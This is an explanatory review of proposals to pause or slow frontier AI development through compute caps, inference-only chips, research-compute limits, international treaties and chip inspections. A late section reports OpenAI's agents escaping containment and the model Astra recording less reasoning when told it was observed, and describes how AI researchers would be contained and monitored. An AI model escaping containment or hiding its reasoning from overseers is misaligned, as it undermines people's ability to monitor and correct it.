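Developers can make a finished model much better without another large training run. Ho's review cites an estimate that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as multiplying its original training compute by 5 to 30. The draft treaty limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used in a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, but that may be enough to apply several such techniques.

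The 16-chip limit also protects this threshold less well. Someone could download a published model and reach 10²³ FLOP on 16 chips in about five months, whereas reaching the main ban's threshold would take four years. Not reporting the run once it passed 10²² FLOP would be illegal, but a five-month run is much easier to hide than a four-year one. The draft's definitions also don't specify whether ten successive runs of 10²² FLOP on the same model count as one run of 10²³ FLOP. Aguirre's counting method would close this gap because it adds the compute from each round of training to the total from all earlier training.

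A cap on training also doesn't limit how long a model may reason at inference. The draft's commentary extends the research ban to better inference methods, but the treaty text mentions only training methods and explicitly excludes prompting from its definition of the methods used to create frontier models. Barnett points out that a model that becomes dangerous only with an enormous amount of inference would need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. But a leading model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Aguirre's speed limit wouldn't prevent this, since 16 chips are thousands of times slower than his cap.

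### When AI does the research

Interviews and employment records are useful only while people do the research. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective if AI systems can do it instead. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models weren't obviously able to contribute much to superintelligence, which is partly why their draft lets people keep using them. That judgement looks less certain now that AI appears to be speeding up research at Anthropic. Today's models probably couldn't replace a team of experts, but they could help a small illegal team get more done. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Scher and colleagues still say the plan would work technically if governments adopted it today, but they warn that further advances could make it less effective.

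A cap on training would slow research done by AI systems as well as by people. Epoch AI quotes an OpenAI researcher who says that many ideas look good in small experiments and then fail in large ones. Without large runs, nobody could learn which ideas work at scale. Ho considers this a reason to expect less from automated research, though he doesn't think it rules out very fast progress. The need for large runs is less reassuring for a treaty, because a secret group would look for methods that work on small clusters and could test them on the chips it already had.

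Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research. The weights of the best publicly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so no country could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. If such a model already existed when a treaty came into force, inspectors would have to check what people were running as well as what they were training, and even 16 unmonitored chips could be too many.

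## Limits on chips and on how companies use them

Barnett worries about small unmonitored clusters because today's AI chips can train or run any model that fits on them. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed replacing those chips with ones that can only run approved models. A separate proposal from November would keep today's chips and limit how much of that hardware companies use to make their models more capable.

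### The hardwired pause

The October proposal is a working paper by academics from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities, who call their plan a "hardwired pause". Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, described it to the magazine Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. People could keep using existing models, but companies couldn't train better ones for perhaps ten years. The paper studies a case in which the United States and China both want to pause if each can check that the other is pausing.

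Governments would have to halt production of training-capable chips and register the existing ones. Those chips would stay in use at first because there would be nothing to replace them with, and inspectors would make sure that they only ran finished models. Owners would retire them once factories were making enough inference-only chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inference-only chips as moderately feasible and estimates that they would take one to four years. If they took three, the old chips would have to serve every customer for almost a third of a ten-year pause.

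*Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen, suggests allowing some training in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared projects.

### What the chips would be unable to do

Holliday says an inference-only chip restricts certain operations that training needs. A model with a single weight shows what these might be. If the weight is 0.5 and the input is 2, the chip multiplies them and gets 1, which completes inference. In training, the chip also compares that result with the right answer, say 1.2, works backwards from the error to find that a larger weight would have done better, changes the weight to 0.54 and tries again. To do this, it has to keep its intermediate results and overwrite the weight. In a large run, thousands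 of chips also have to keep exchanging their proposed changes.

A designer could make any of these steps slow or impossible, but can't leave out multiplication, because inference needs it too. This is why some of today's inference chips aren't good enough for a treaty. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, people could probably repurpose some of them for training without much effort, so new chips would have to be designed to train models poorly.

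The strictest design builds the model into the circuits. Such a chip can't change a weight from 0.5 to 0.54, because the 0.5 is part of the wiring. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes an existing example, the HC1 from the Canadian company Taalas, which contains a small Meta model with 8 billion weights. At that density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 chips. Taalas claims that the HC1 produces text 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200. Researchers led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences have proposed a similar design in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), so China has some expertise in such chips too.

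Even the HC1 is not completely fixed, because it has rewritable memory for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a model. A chip designed for a treaty would have to exclude adapters or accept only approved ones.

Processing a long prompt is the hardest part of inference to move onto a chip that is useless for training, because it uses much the same arithmetic as the first stage of a training step. Chip makers have begun to divide inference between general-purpose chips that process the prompt and specialised chips that generate the answer, as AI Central's *Tools For The Job* explains.

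### Reinforcement learning

Much of the recent progress in AI comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and is then trained to favour whatever worked. Producing the attempts is inference. Suppose a company uses 80,000 chips for this and 20,000 to update the model's weights. If inference-only chips could produce the attempts, someone breaking the pause would have to hide only 20,000 training-capable chips instead of 100,000.

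Restricting the chips to approved models would close most of this gap. After the first update, the model would no longer be the approved one, so the chips would not run it. Chips with the weights in their wiring would instead keep producing attempts from the old version, and those attempts would become less useful as the new model diverged from the old one. The restriction to approved models may therefore matter more than the missing operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that controls designed only to monitor training will become increasingly inadequate, and finds that almost nobody has worked on controls for inference.

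The restriction also addresses the problem Barnett raises of dangerous models that already exist, since the chips couldn't run them. But someone has to choose the approved models, and testers couldn't say whether OpenAI's Astra was safe. A mistake would be hard to correct. According to Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference*, Taalas can update a model by changing two layers of the chip, but only before the chip leaves the factory. If someone found a serious flaw three years into the pause, owners would have to replace their chips or rely on filters outside the model.

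### Who makes the chips

Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz come from only a few places. AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, and *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, lists SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the three main suppliers.

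China is trying to make everything itself. Its largest chip maker, SMIC, can produce AI chips without ASML's best machines, but many of the chips are defective. Fithian says China can build the second-best type of machine, but still needs foreign parts to do so. He thinks a superpower that refused to pause could still be slowed a lot, but that forcing a superpower to pause would be much harder than reaching an agreement with it to do so.

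These bottlenecks make it fairly easy to stop chip production but harder to allow only one kind of chip. The same factories and machines would make both inference-only and training-capable chips, so knowing where ASML's machines are would not be enough. Inspectors would have to check what each factory was making. Eichengreen and his co-authors accept this and say governments would have to strictly monitor chip production.

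### The chips that already exist

Bottlenecks don't help with chips that people have already bought. Fithian answers that these chips are expensive business equipment, so owners have purchase records and declare the chips to reduce their taxes. The AI researcher David Krueger, another co-author of the working paper, says in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026) that governments could find and control more than 99.9% of existing chips.

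The missing chips could still matter. Fithian estimates that training Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If the world had 10 million such chips, the missing 0.1% would be 10,000. Even if one group owned them all, it would need about ten times as long to repeat the run, or roughly three to five years. But if training became three times as efficient each year, even with large experiments paused, after about two years the group could repeat the run in the original four to six months. It would then have a model roughly as good as Astra.

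The 99.9% estimate is probably most reliable for American data centres. Tax records are much less useful for smuggled chips, whose paper trail is deliberately incomplete, and these are the chips governments would most suspect each other of hiding. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* warns that ruling out a secret project on leftover chips will become harder, and that this may tempt governments to spy on people.

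Registering the large owners needn't lead to that. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares similar rules for chip factories, buyers and data centres with American rules on medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers also have to register and accept inspections. The author guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. The comparison fits companies with thousands of chips well, but not a search for the last few chips in private hands.

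The "Compute Pause Button", a related design from 2025, is less drastic. It would restrict access to computing power through limits and licences built into general-purpose chips, so owners wouldn't have to scrap them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a version in which a training run would need approval from a majority of a fixed group of governments. Such a system would be easier to reverse than a hardwired pause, but the chips could still train new models if someone bypassed the restrictions.

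### Limiting the share of compute used for research

Governments could also slow AI development without changing any hardware. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose holding down the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. Their system has four steps:

1. The company logs every job its chips do, including who started it, which model and data it used, and whether the results feed into training.
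2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI and human reviewers then classify each job by whether it improves capabilities, and the company estimates how much compute was idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and known errors.
4. An outside auditor checks the published figures.

They illustrate the result with an example company:

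| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Improving capabilities | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards, other research and idle chips | 15% | 29% |

The 66% is 64% for research and development plus 2% for customers' requests that the company later uses in training. If the company had 100,000 chips, the number used to develop better models would fall from 66,000 to 20,000, while customers would get 51,000 instead of 19,000.

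Cutting a company's research compute by 70% would slow its progress by less than 70%, because each step up in ability takes several times more compute than the last, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the cut would set the size of the company's runs back by about nine months, though having fewer chips for experiments would also slow its search for better methods.

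The company could also buy more chips. If it had 330,000, a 20% share would again be 66,000. Regulators would then have to keep lowering the share or limit the total. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* prefers a hard cap on the total compute that companies use for internal research, which avoids this problem.

Officials could check whether the compute limit was working by measuring the models as well as the chips. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested tracking the *perplexity* of its base models, a measure of how badly they predict text. If perplexity kept falling as fast as before, the limit would be too loose. But base-model perplexity would miss improvements from later reinforcement learning, so it couldn't replace the limit.

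### Deciding what counts as capability research

Reinforcement learning is less of a problem for this limit than for inference-only chips. Dean and Larsen classify the model's attempts at training tasks as internal inference, but any internal inference that helps to train a more capable model counts towards the capabilities share. A company therefore can't escape the limit by doing more inference and less training, provided the logs correctly record what the inference was for.

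Safety research is harder to classify. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also makes the model safer. Suppose the example company uses 10% of its compute for safety research, and half of that research also makes its models more useful. That half, 5% of its compute, would come out of its 20%, leaving 15% for everything else that improves its models.

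Under this rule, companies gain little by relabelling ordinary research as safety work. But some of the most valuable safety research has to compete for scarce compute, even though the main reason for slowing down is to give that research time. A separate allowance for work with both effects would help, but auditors would then have to enforce another boundary. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition, but say the exact one matters little as long as companies can't use supposedly harmless research to make their models much more capable.

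### How accurate the audit would be

Dean and Larsen think their basic four-step audit, described above, is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. The 6% figure is an estimate for a system that doesn't exist yet.

If the 6% error means 6% of a company's total compute, a reported share of 20% could be as high as 26%. That is 30% more capability research than the company declared, but still far below 66%. The same error would be much too large for enforcing a complete ban on training, because at a company with a million chips it would amount to 60,000 chips, more than half the number Fithian gives for Astra.

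Published samples would help readers find mistakes. Each report would describe perhaps 30 projects that the company says don't improve capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of that compute was in the wrong category, the sample would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time. If only 2% was, the chance would be about 45% for one report and 97% over six. These odds hold only if a reader can recognise a misclassified project from its description, which a dishonest company would try to prevent. The sample also can't include compute that the company never logged.

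For this reason, Dean and Larsen want legal penalties for false reports. Companies could first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California law SB 53 already requires, and later move them to financial reports. Executives who may be personally liable have a good reason to find out what their researchers are doing.

### What the limits would cost

Krueger says a hardwired pause wouldn't "tank" the American economy, since people could keep using AI. That is plausible for businesses that use AI, but AI companies and chip makers have more to lose. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that stopped all capability research would have to sell more than four times as much inference to keep the same chips in use. *Are we slowing down AI progress?* (September 2026), from the investment firm Invesco, describes better models and wider use as the two main sources of demand for compute.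 Invesco expects worry about a slowdown to be short-lived, but partly because it doubts that companies will slow down much, so its forecast offers little reassurance about a ten-year pause.

Customers would also lose flexibility. The analysts in Network World's report warn that a chip with a built-in model becomes worthless when the model is out of date, and that firms would need different hardware for different tasks. Eichengreen and his co-authors reply that frontier models would go out of date more slowly during a pause, which answers the objection about obsolescence better than the one about needing different hardware. They also acknowledge that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position.

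Compute reallocation would be much easier on the industry, because the example company would have 2.7 times as much compute to sell to its customers. The company would still give up research that its rivals might continue, so few companies would do it alone. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour a conditional version. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer automation or wider use of existing AI. Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that isn't sure the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they say their version will be impossible without preparation now.

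### When the limits end

Some people worry that a pause would lead to a sudden jump in capability afterwards, because hardware would keep improving while nobody could use it for larger training runs. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* calls this a *hardware overhang* and finds no examples of one in other technologies. That is mildly reassuring, though few other technologies have gone through a comparable pause.

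A hardwired pause should make the jump smaller, since companies would have retired their old training chips and would need to wait for factories to make new ones. Under compute reallocation, companies would still have their chips. A company that went from using 20% of its compute for capability research back to 66% could more than triple that research overnight, and increase it further if it had bought chips in the meantime. Regulators could reduce the jump by raising the permitted share a few percentage points at a time.

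## How the proposed treaties are built

A country that retires its training chips or cuts back its companies' research falls behind any rival that doesn't. Most authors who want strict limits therefore also want a treaty. They disagree about who should run it, what members should get in return and when it should end.

### A halt run by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues would give the main decisions to an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China. The Council could later admit other powerful states, or states with particular leverage over AI development. All members would have to agree before the Council could act. A Technical Body would track chips and supervise permitted training, led by a director-general whom the Council would appoint for four years and could recall. Either the United States or China could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

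The director-general could still act alone in an emergency. For example, if researchers found a way to train models with a tenth of the usual compute, the director-general could cut the limit on training runs from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP the same day. The new limit would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

A deadlock would therefore leave the old rule in place. This is reassuring when one government wants to loosen the limits, since the other can refuse, but it is a problem when the limits need tightening, because better training methods would keep making them less effective while the Council argued. Negotiators could avoid this by writing into the treaty a schedule that lowers the limits over time unless both governments agree to stop it.

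Members would give up large training runs and much of their AI research. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would also lose its technological lead, and that inspections could leak sensitive information. In return, members would get some protection against anyone else's superintelligence and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Members would deny AI chips to countries that did not join.

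Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, would need a special arrangement because of its disputed status. It already has a similar one for nuclear inspections, which it accepts under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it doesn't belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The treaty would start with transparency and confidence-building measures, then add restrictions as political will grew. Once the full agreement took effect, members would have 120 days to register all their larger chip clusters and move them to declared sites.

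Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions for lifting the halt open, but suggest several:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over years, of solving the problems they set out to solve.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI.
- A globally monitored project is ready to develop AI cautiously.

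Leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Because the Council acts by consensus, either government could keep the halt going after the other was satisfied.

### A commission or a single laboratory

*A Narrow Path* would give more countries a formal role. It proposes an international commission to oversee the limits, a tribunal to settle disputes, and a joint laboratory where members would pool their research. National rules would come first, to keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least twenty years. The international system would then make those limits last, and people would try to build controllable transformative AI only after that.

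In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else, share the benefits fairly and leave companies free to build narrow systems.

A single laboratory would remove the race between companies, but it would also put the most powerful technology in one place. If a faction took control of MAGIC or a thief stole its best model, no rival laboratory would have anything comparable. The MAGIC proposal doesn't address whether a worldwide moratorium is politically feasible. The United States made a similar offer in 1946, when the Baruch Plan would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, rejected it.

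A joint laboratory might be easier to accept after a halt than before one, because governments would by then have some experience of checking on each other and no company would have a half-finished frontier model to surrender. Scher and colleagues' condition of a globally monitored project lends this idea some support.

### Plan A

The most detailed of these plans is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario from July 2026. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, says the central assumption is that the American government makes only good decisions while every other government behaves realistically.

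The scenario goes roughly like this:

1. In the late 2020s an American president offers China a joint system of regulation. China accepts because it shares some of the same fears, and because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.
2. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips, find nearly all the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. Training stops for about six months.
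3. In the early 2030s companies start training more capable models again, under a ceiling that both countries raise together.
4. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the most brilliant humans and put those models to work on alignment.
5. Around 2040, once people are very confident that AI is aligned, they give it the final say over such things as launching nuclear weapons. Humans keep control of ordinary policy.

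The last step requires much more trust in AI than anything in MIRI's draft, so a government could sensibly accept the earlier steps and refuse that one.

Companies would also have to publish almost all their AI research, though not their model weights. Outside scientists could then check safety claims, and a company would gain little from racing to find a better algorithm that its rivals would see immediately. But secret projects could read the research too. The AI Futures Project guesses, very roughly, that about two thirds of algorithmic progress would leak this way, compared with 14% if companies kept their researchers inside sealed sites. It accepts the leaks because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects.

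To discourage cheating, China and the United States would each build new data centres within reach of the other's forces, China in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each government would be expected to destroy its own compute before the other could seize it.

Axios' *First look* (2026) notes that the plan would spread power across more companies and countries, the opposite of MAGIC's approach. Smaller countries would still have little say. *Introducing Plan A* describes them as observers who would follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth.

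### What happens when the two governments disagree

In one 2031 episode of Plan A, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American ones want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

The blog post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this is only half an agreement. Governments usually sign treaties to replace this kind of confrontation with a procedure, and they would be reluctant to put their economies at a rival's mercy without such a procedure. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include, that even this loose arrangement would be better than the current situation, and that better ideas were welcome.

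The criticism is fair, but a written procedure wouldn't remove the problem. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, two governments with vetoes could still end up negotiating by telephone. If they failed to agree on a new method, larger training runs couldn't use it, because the draft would permit those runs to use only methods on an approved list. Under Plan A, the method would apparently stay legal until somebody obtained a ban.

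The two governments also have to agree on who gains. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that these concessions would make the plan unacceptable in Washington, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. The proposal by Scher and colleagues has a milder version of this problem. It would freeze the frontier for everyone, but America would still give up the chance to extend its lead.

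Ordinary users would lose some privacy as well. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, Plan A would let only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide serve customers with a full guarantee that nobody keeps their requests, while up to 100 billion could run without one. The fully private share would be about one in a million. This would be a serious loss if people come to use AI for legal advice and political campaigns. The scenario's author replied that the plan would still work reasonably well with a much larger private share.

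### A treaty that waits for danger

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional treaty in 2025. Developers above a compute threshold would accept audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

This is easier to sign than an immediate halt because governments don't have to agree first on when superintelligence will arrive. A government that thinks it is fifty years away would expect to lose very little by signing, while one that thinks it is three years away would get a commitment to stop in time.

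But they would have to agree later that the danger had arrived, when the leading country would have the most to lose by stopping. Scher and colleagues object that this agreement could come too late. Testers can be unsure even about a finished model, as they were with OpenAI's Astra, so the institutes would need a rule for uncertain cases. The treaty's pause might begin almost immediately if an inconclusive audit were enough to trigger it, and might never begin otherwise.

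| Design | Who decides | Members give up | Members gain | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China, each with a veto | Large training runs and much AI research | Protection from a rival's superintelligence; use of existing AI | Transparency, then a full halt | When both governments accept that AI is safe enough |
| *A Narrow Path* | An international commission and a tribunal | Superintelligence and other dangerous AI | Shared research and a stable system | National rules, then a treaty | At least twenty years without superintelligence |
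| Plan A | United States and China, by bargaining | Secret research and much privacy | More capable AI at an equal pace | Joint control of chips and a short pause | Handover to aligned AI, around 2040 |
| Conditional treaty | A network of AI safety institutes | Unaudited training of large models | Freedom to continue while the risk is acceptable | Audits, with a pause only if needed | A pause lasts until the risk is acceptable |
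| MAGIC | A consortium of member states | All advanced AI work outside one laboratory | A share of the laboratory's benefits | A moratorium on everyone else | No fixed date |

### Two powers or everyone

The United States and China can negotiate faster than 190 governments, and they have most of the leading AI companies. But Scher and colleagues expect a deal binding only those two to hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. The Council they propose is small, but the ban has to cover every country, through membership or pressure.

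Even a two-power deal would need help from the countries that supply chips and chip-making machines, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. These governments could reasonably ask for a vote in return. Giving them seats on the Council would make the treaty more legitimate, but if each new member also got a veto, limits would become harder to tighten as the Council grew. It might be better to let a large majority tighten limits quickly and allow vetoes only on loosening them.

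Universal membership matters more as the number of chips needed to build dangerous AI falls. As long as a frontier training run needs 100,000 chips, only a few countries could plausibly defy the treaty. If a few hundred were enough, almost any country could, and a deal between two powers would look more like policing the rest of the world than arms control.

### Starting at home or abroad

Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would need only about six months to catch up during an American pause. The AI Futures Project earlier estimated roughly a year. By either estimate, a unilateral pause makes sense only if the government has a useful purpose for the time, such as negotiating.

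In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, favours regulating at home first and then inviting China to match the rules. Amodei proposes a similar order, but he would first have companies in democracies agree on limits.

This approach works best for measures that do little harm to the country adopting them if no other country follows. The United States could register large chip clusters, require audits and protect whistleblowers without slowing its companies much, and it would need all of these for a treaty anyway. A cap on training is riskier, because the first country to adopt one would hold back its own companies while others continued. Congress could reduce that risk by passing a cap that takes effect only when China adopts an equivalent one.

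A country can help start a treaty by restricting itself first, but that doesn't make other countries comply. In 1969 President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons, and a treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme.

### What earlier treaties achieved

Aaron Scher argued in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that such governance has precedents. He and his co-authors say that earlier treaties show governments can adopt similar measures, but do not show that the measures would work for AI.

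The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970 and has 191 members. Without it, many more states would probably have nuclear weapons, although India, Pakistan and Israel built them outside the treaty and North Korea left it. Most people would call this a partial success, but Scher and colleagues think one superintelligence could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so an AI treaty with four exceptions would have failed.

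The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1991 START treaty on and off for nine years, and it took another three to enter into force. The treaty led each side to retire more than 4,000 warheads. If talks on AI began in January 2027 and went at the same speed, an AI treaty would take effect in 2039, nine years after superintelligence arrives in the AI Futures Project's default scenario.

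Governments can negotiate treaties faster when their leaders are frightened. Negotiators finished the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests in under two weeks, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. But governments had been discussing test bans for years, which is a good argument for drafting an AI treaty before anyone is ready to sign it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the best record on disarmament. Its members declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them. In 2023, 26 years after the convention entered into force, the United States eliminated the last declared stockpile. However, investigators found that Syria used sarin in 2017, four years after joining.

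The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The secret Soviet bioweapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and lasted until about the end of the Cold War. This precedent is especially worrying for AI research because a computer, like a biological laboratory, can look much the same whether its work is harmless or not. Large training runs are easier to police because they need scarce chips and a lot of electricity.

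AI also differs from all these weapons in its commercial value. No large industry depended on selling nerve gas, whereas AI companies hope to sell more capable models to nearly everyone. Governments that agreed to limits would forgo tax revenue and medical progress as well as military power.

The warning signals also differ. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can see it. *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues, in a reply to the scenario's author, that the equivalent signal for AI would be a divided panel of experts deciding that something dangerous might be happening. A threat to destroy a rival's data centres is less credible, and more open to abuse, when nobody can agree on what should trigger it.

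A treaty against superintelligence is easier in one respect than nuclear arms control because nobody has a superintelligence to give up, whereas nuclear states had to limit weapons they already possessed. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for acting early. But that protocol bans only the use and transfer of the weapons, while a treaty against superintelligence has to prevent anyone from making one, even by accident.

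### Years or decades

Scher and colleagues want a treaty that can last for decades, though leaders could end it sooner if they judged a shorter halt acceptable. They think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is and society would also need time to deal with problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.

The AI Futures Project worries about how long any deal would last. *Introducing Plan A* notes that START and its successor lasted a few decades before the arrangement lapsed in 2026, while the Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years. If a treaty had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 77% chance of lasting five years, 60% of lasting ten and 36% of lasting twenty. At 2% a year, its chance of lasting twenty years would be 67%.

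The project has other reasons to hurry. It estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need a little over a decade to cause an explosive increase in AI capability. Cheaper training would make secret projects easier. A long delay is also risky because AI might have helped prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war.

These reasons support using the time well, but they only weakly support resuming development on a fixed date. If alignment is still unsolved after ten years, the possibility that the treaty will collapse later doesn't make it safe to end it then. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders would have to compare the risk from a secret project with the risk from an open race. A treaty should therefore have no expiry date but require regular reviews, perhaps every two years, at which governments could relax some limits before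 others.

A treaty's withdrawal rules matter as much as its intended length. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice. If an AI treaty had the same rule and a withdrawing country had kept enough chips to repeat Astra's four-to-six-month training run, other countries would have seven to nine months between the withdrawal notice and the finished model. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could extend this to a decade or more, but people would lose much of the AI they already use. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips under monitoring.

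### Could AI shorten the halt?

Plan A relies on AI to do most of the alignment research. Billions of copies of models as capable as the best human scientists would work on it inside data centres they can't leave. The data centres' connections would be so slow that smuggling out a model's weights would take decades, guards would search visitors for storage devices, and AI from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. *Introducing Plan A* gives this stage about ten years, but its own dates, from the mid-2030s to a handover around 2040, allow only about five.

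Scher and colleagues at MIRI doubt that people should rely on early AGI to solve the problem. It may not be capable enough to do so quickly, and more capable systems would be more dangerous to use. The early systems would also have to be already aligned, or controlled well enough that people could get honest work out of them. The researchers think both are unlikely, and that it would be hard to be confident of either.

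Events in 2026 support some of this caution. OpenAI's agents escaped containment, and Astra wrote down less of its reasoning when testers told it someone was reading. Astra's behavior is a problem for Plan A, which depends partly on reading what models write. Plan A's containment would be much stronger than OpenAI's. But good containment doesn't show whether a proposed alignment method is correct, and an untrustworthy model could propose one with a subtle flaw.

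More AI researchers also can't speed up some steps. Suppose human scientists would need twenty years to find an alignment method, and governments then want to see it work on weaker systems for five. If AI cut the search to two years, the halt would still last seven. Scher and colleagues demand a record of success over years, which would set a minimum length for the halt in the same way.

A halt wouldn't rule out all automated safety research. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models, which already speed up the work of AI researchers. Governments could use these models for alignment research without training anything more capable, and have human experts check the results. If the models made real progress, there would be a case for a shorter halt, or for allowing slightly more capable models under supervision. If they didn't, governments would have learned this without taking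 the larger risk in Plan A.

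## Checking that states comply

Neither the United States nor China would accept a long halt based only on the other's promise to comply. Inspectors would have to locate existing chips, track new ones, determine how each site uses them, and search for undeclared sites and research.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early scheme for checking compliance. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, which an inspector could retrieve. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove which run a snapshot came from. If a developer couldn't match a snapshot to a declared run, the chip had probably been training something else. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain, so that nobody could collect a large number of untracked chips. Shavit wanted to leave consumer computers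 alone and keep developers' models and data private.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four claims that inspectors have to check:

1. Declared work happened as described.
2. The declared work follows the rules.
3. Known data centres do no other large-scale work.
4. There are no hidden data centres.

A government that wants to cheat will do so on whichever claim is hardest to check. The chance of catching it is therefore roughly the chance that the weakest check detects the cheating, however good the other checks are.

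### Finding and tracking chips

Scher and colleagues would start with the chips' physical location, because inspectors can't yet verify from a distance what a chip is doing. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips using sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity consumption and tips from whistleblowers. They could also demand *challenge inspections* of suspected sites. Voluntary declarations wouldn't be enough, since each government would assume the other was holding some chips back.

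A visit proves where a chip is, but not what it has been used for. It also reveals where a country's data centres are, which could help a rival choose targets in a war. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates inspections of this kind as deployable today, but notes that they need a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which would add destructive tests of sample chips and constant checks for deception, are not yet feasible.

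New chips are easier to follow because they come from a few factories. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples of them from manufacture to destruction, perhaps with cameras and identity marks that are hard to forge. If a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, inspectors who ask to see 300 chosen at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If only 1,000 are missing, the chance falls to 26%. If only 16 are missing, inspectors would need to ask for about 170,000 chips to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 16.

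The usual model for inspections is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the agency's tools with possible AI equivalents. The IAEA keeps accounts of nuclear material and uses inspections, cameras, satellite images and environmental samples. AI inspectors would probably feel the lack of environmental samples most, because a swab can pick up traces of enriched uranium but a chip leaves no residue that shows which model it trained.

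### What a known site is doing

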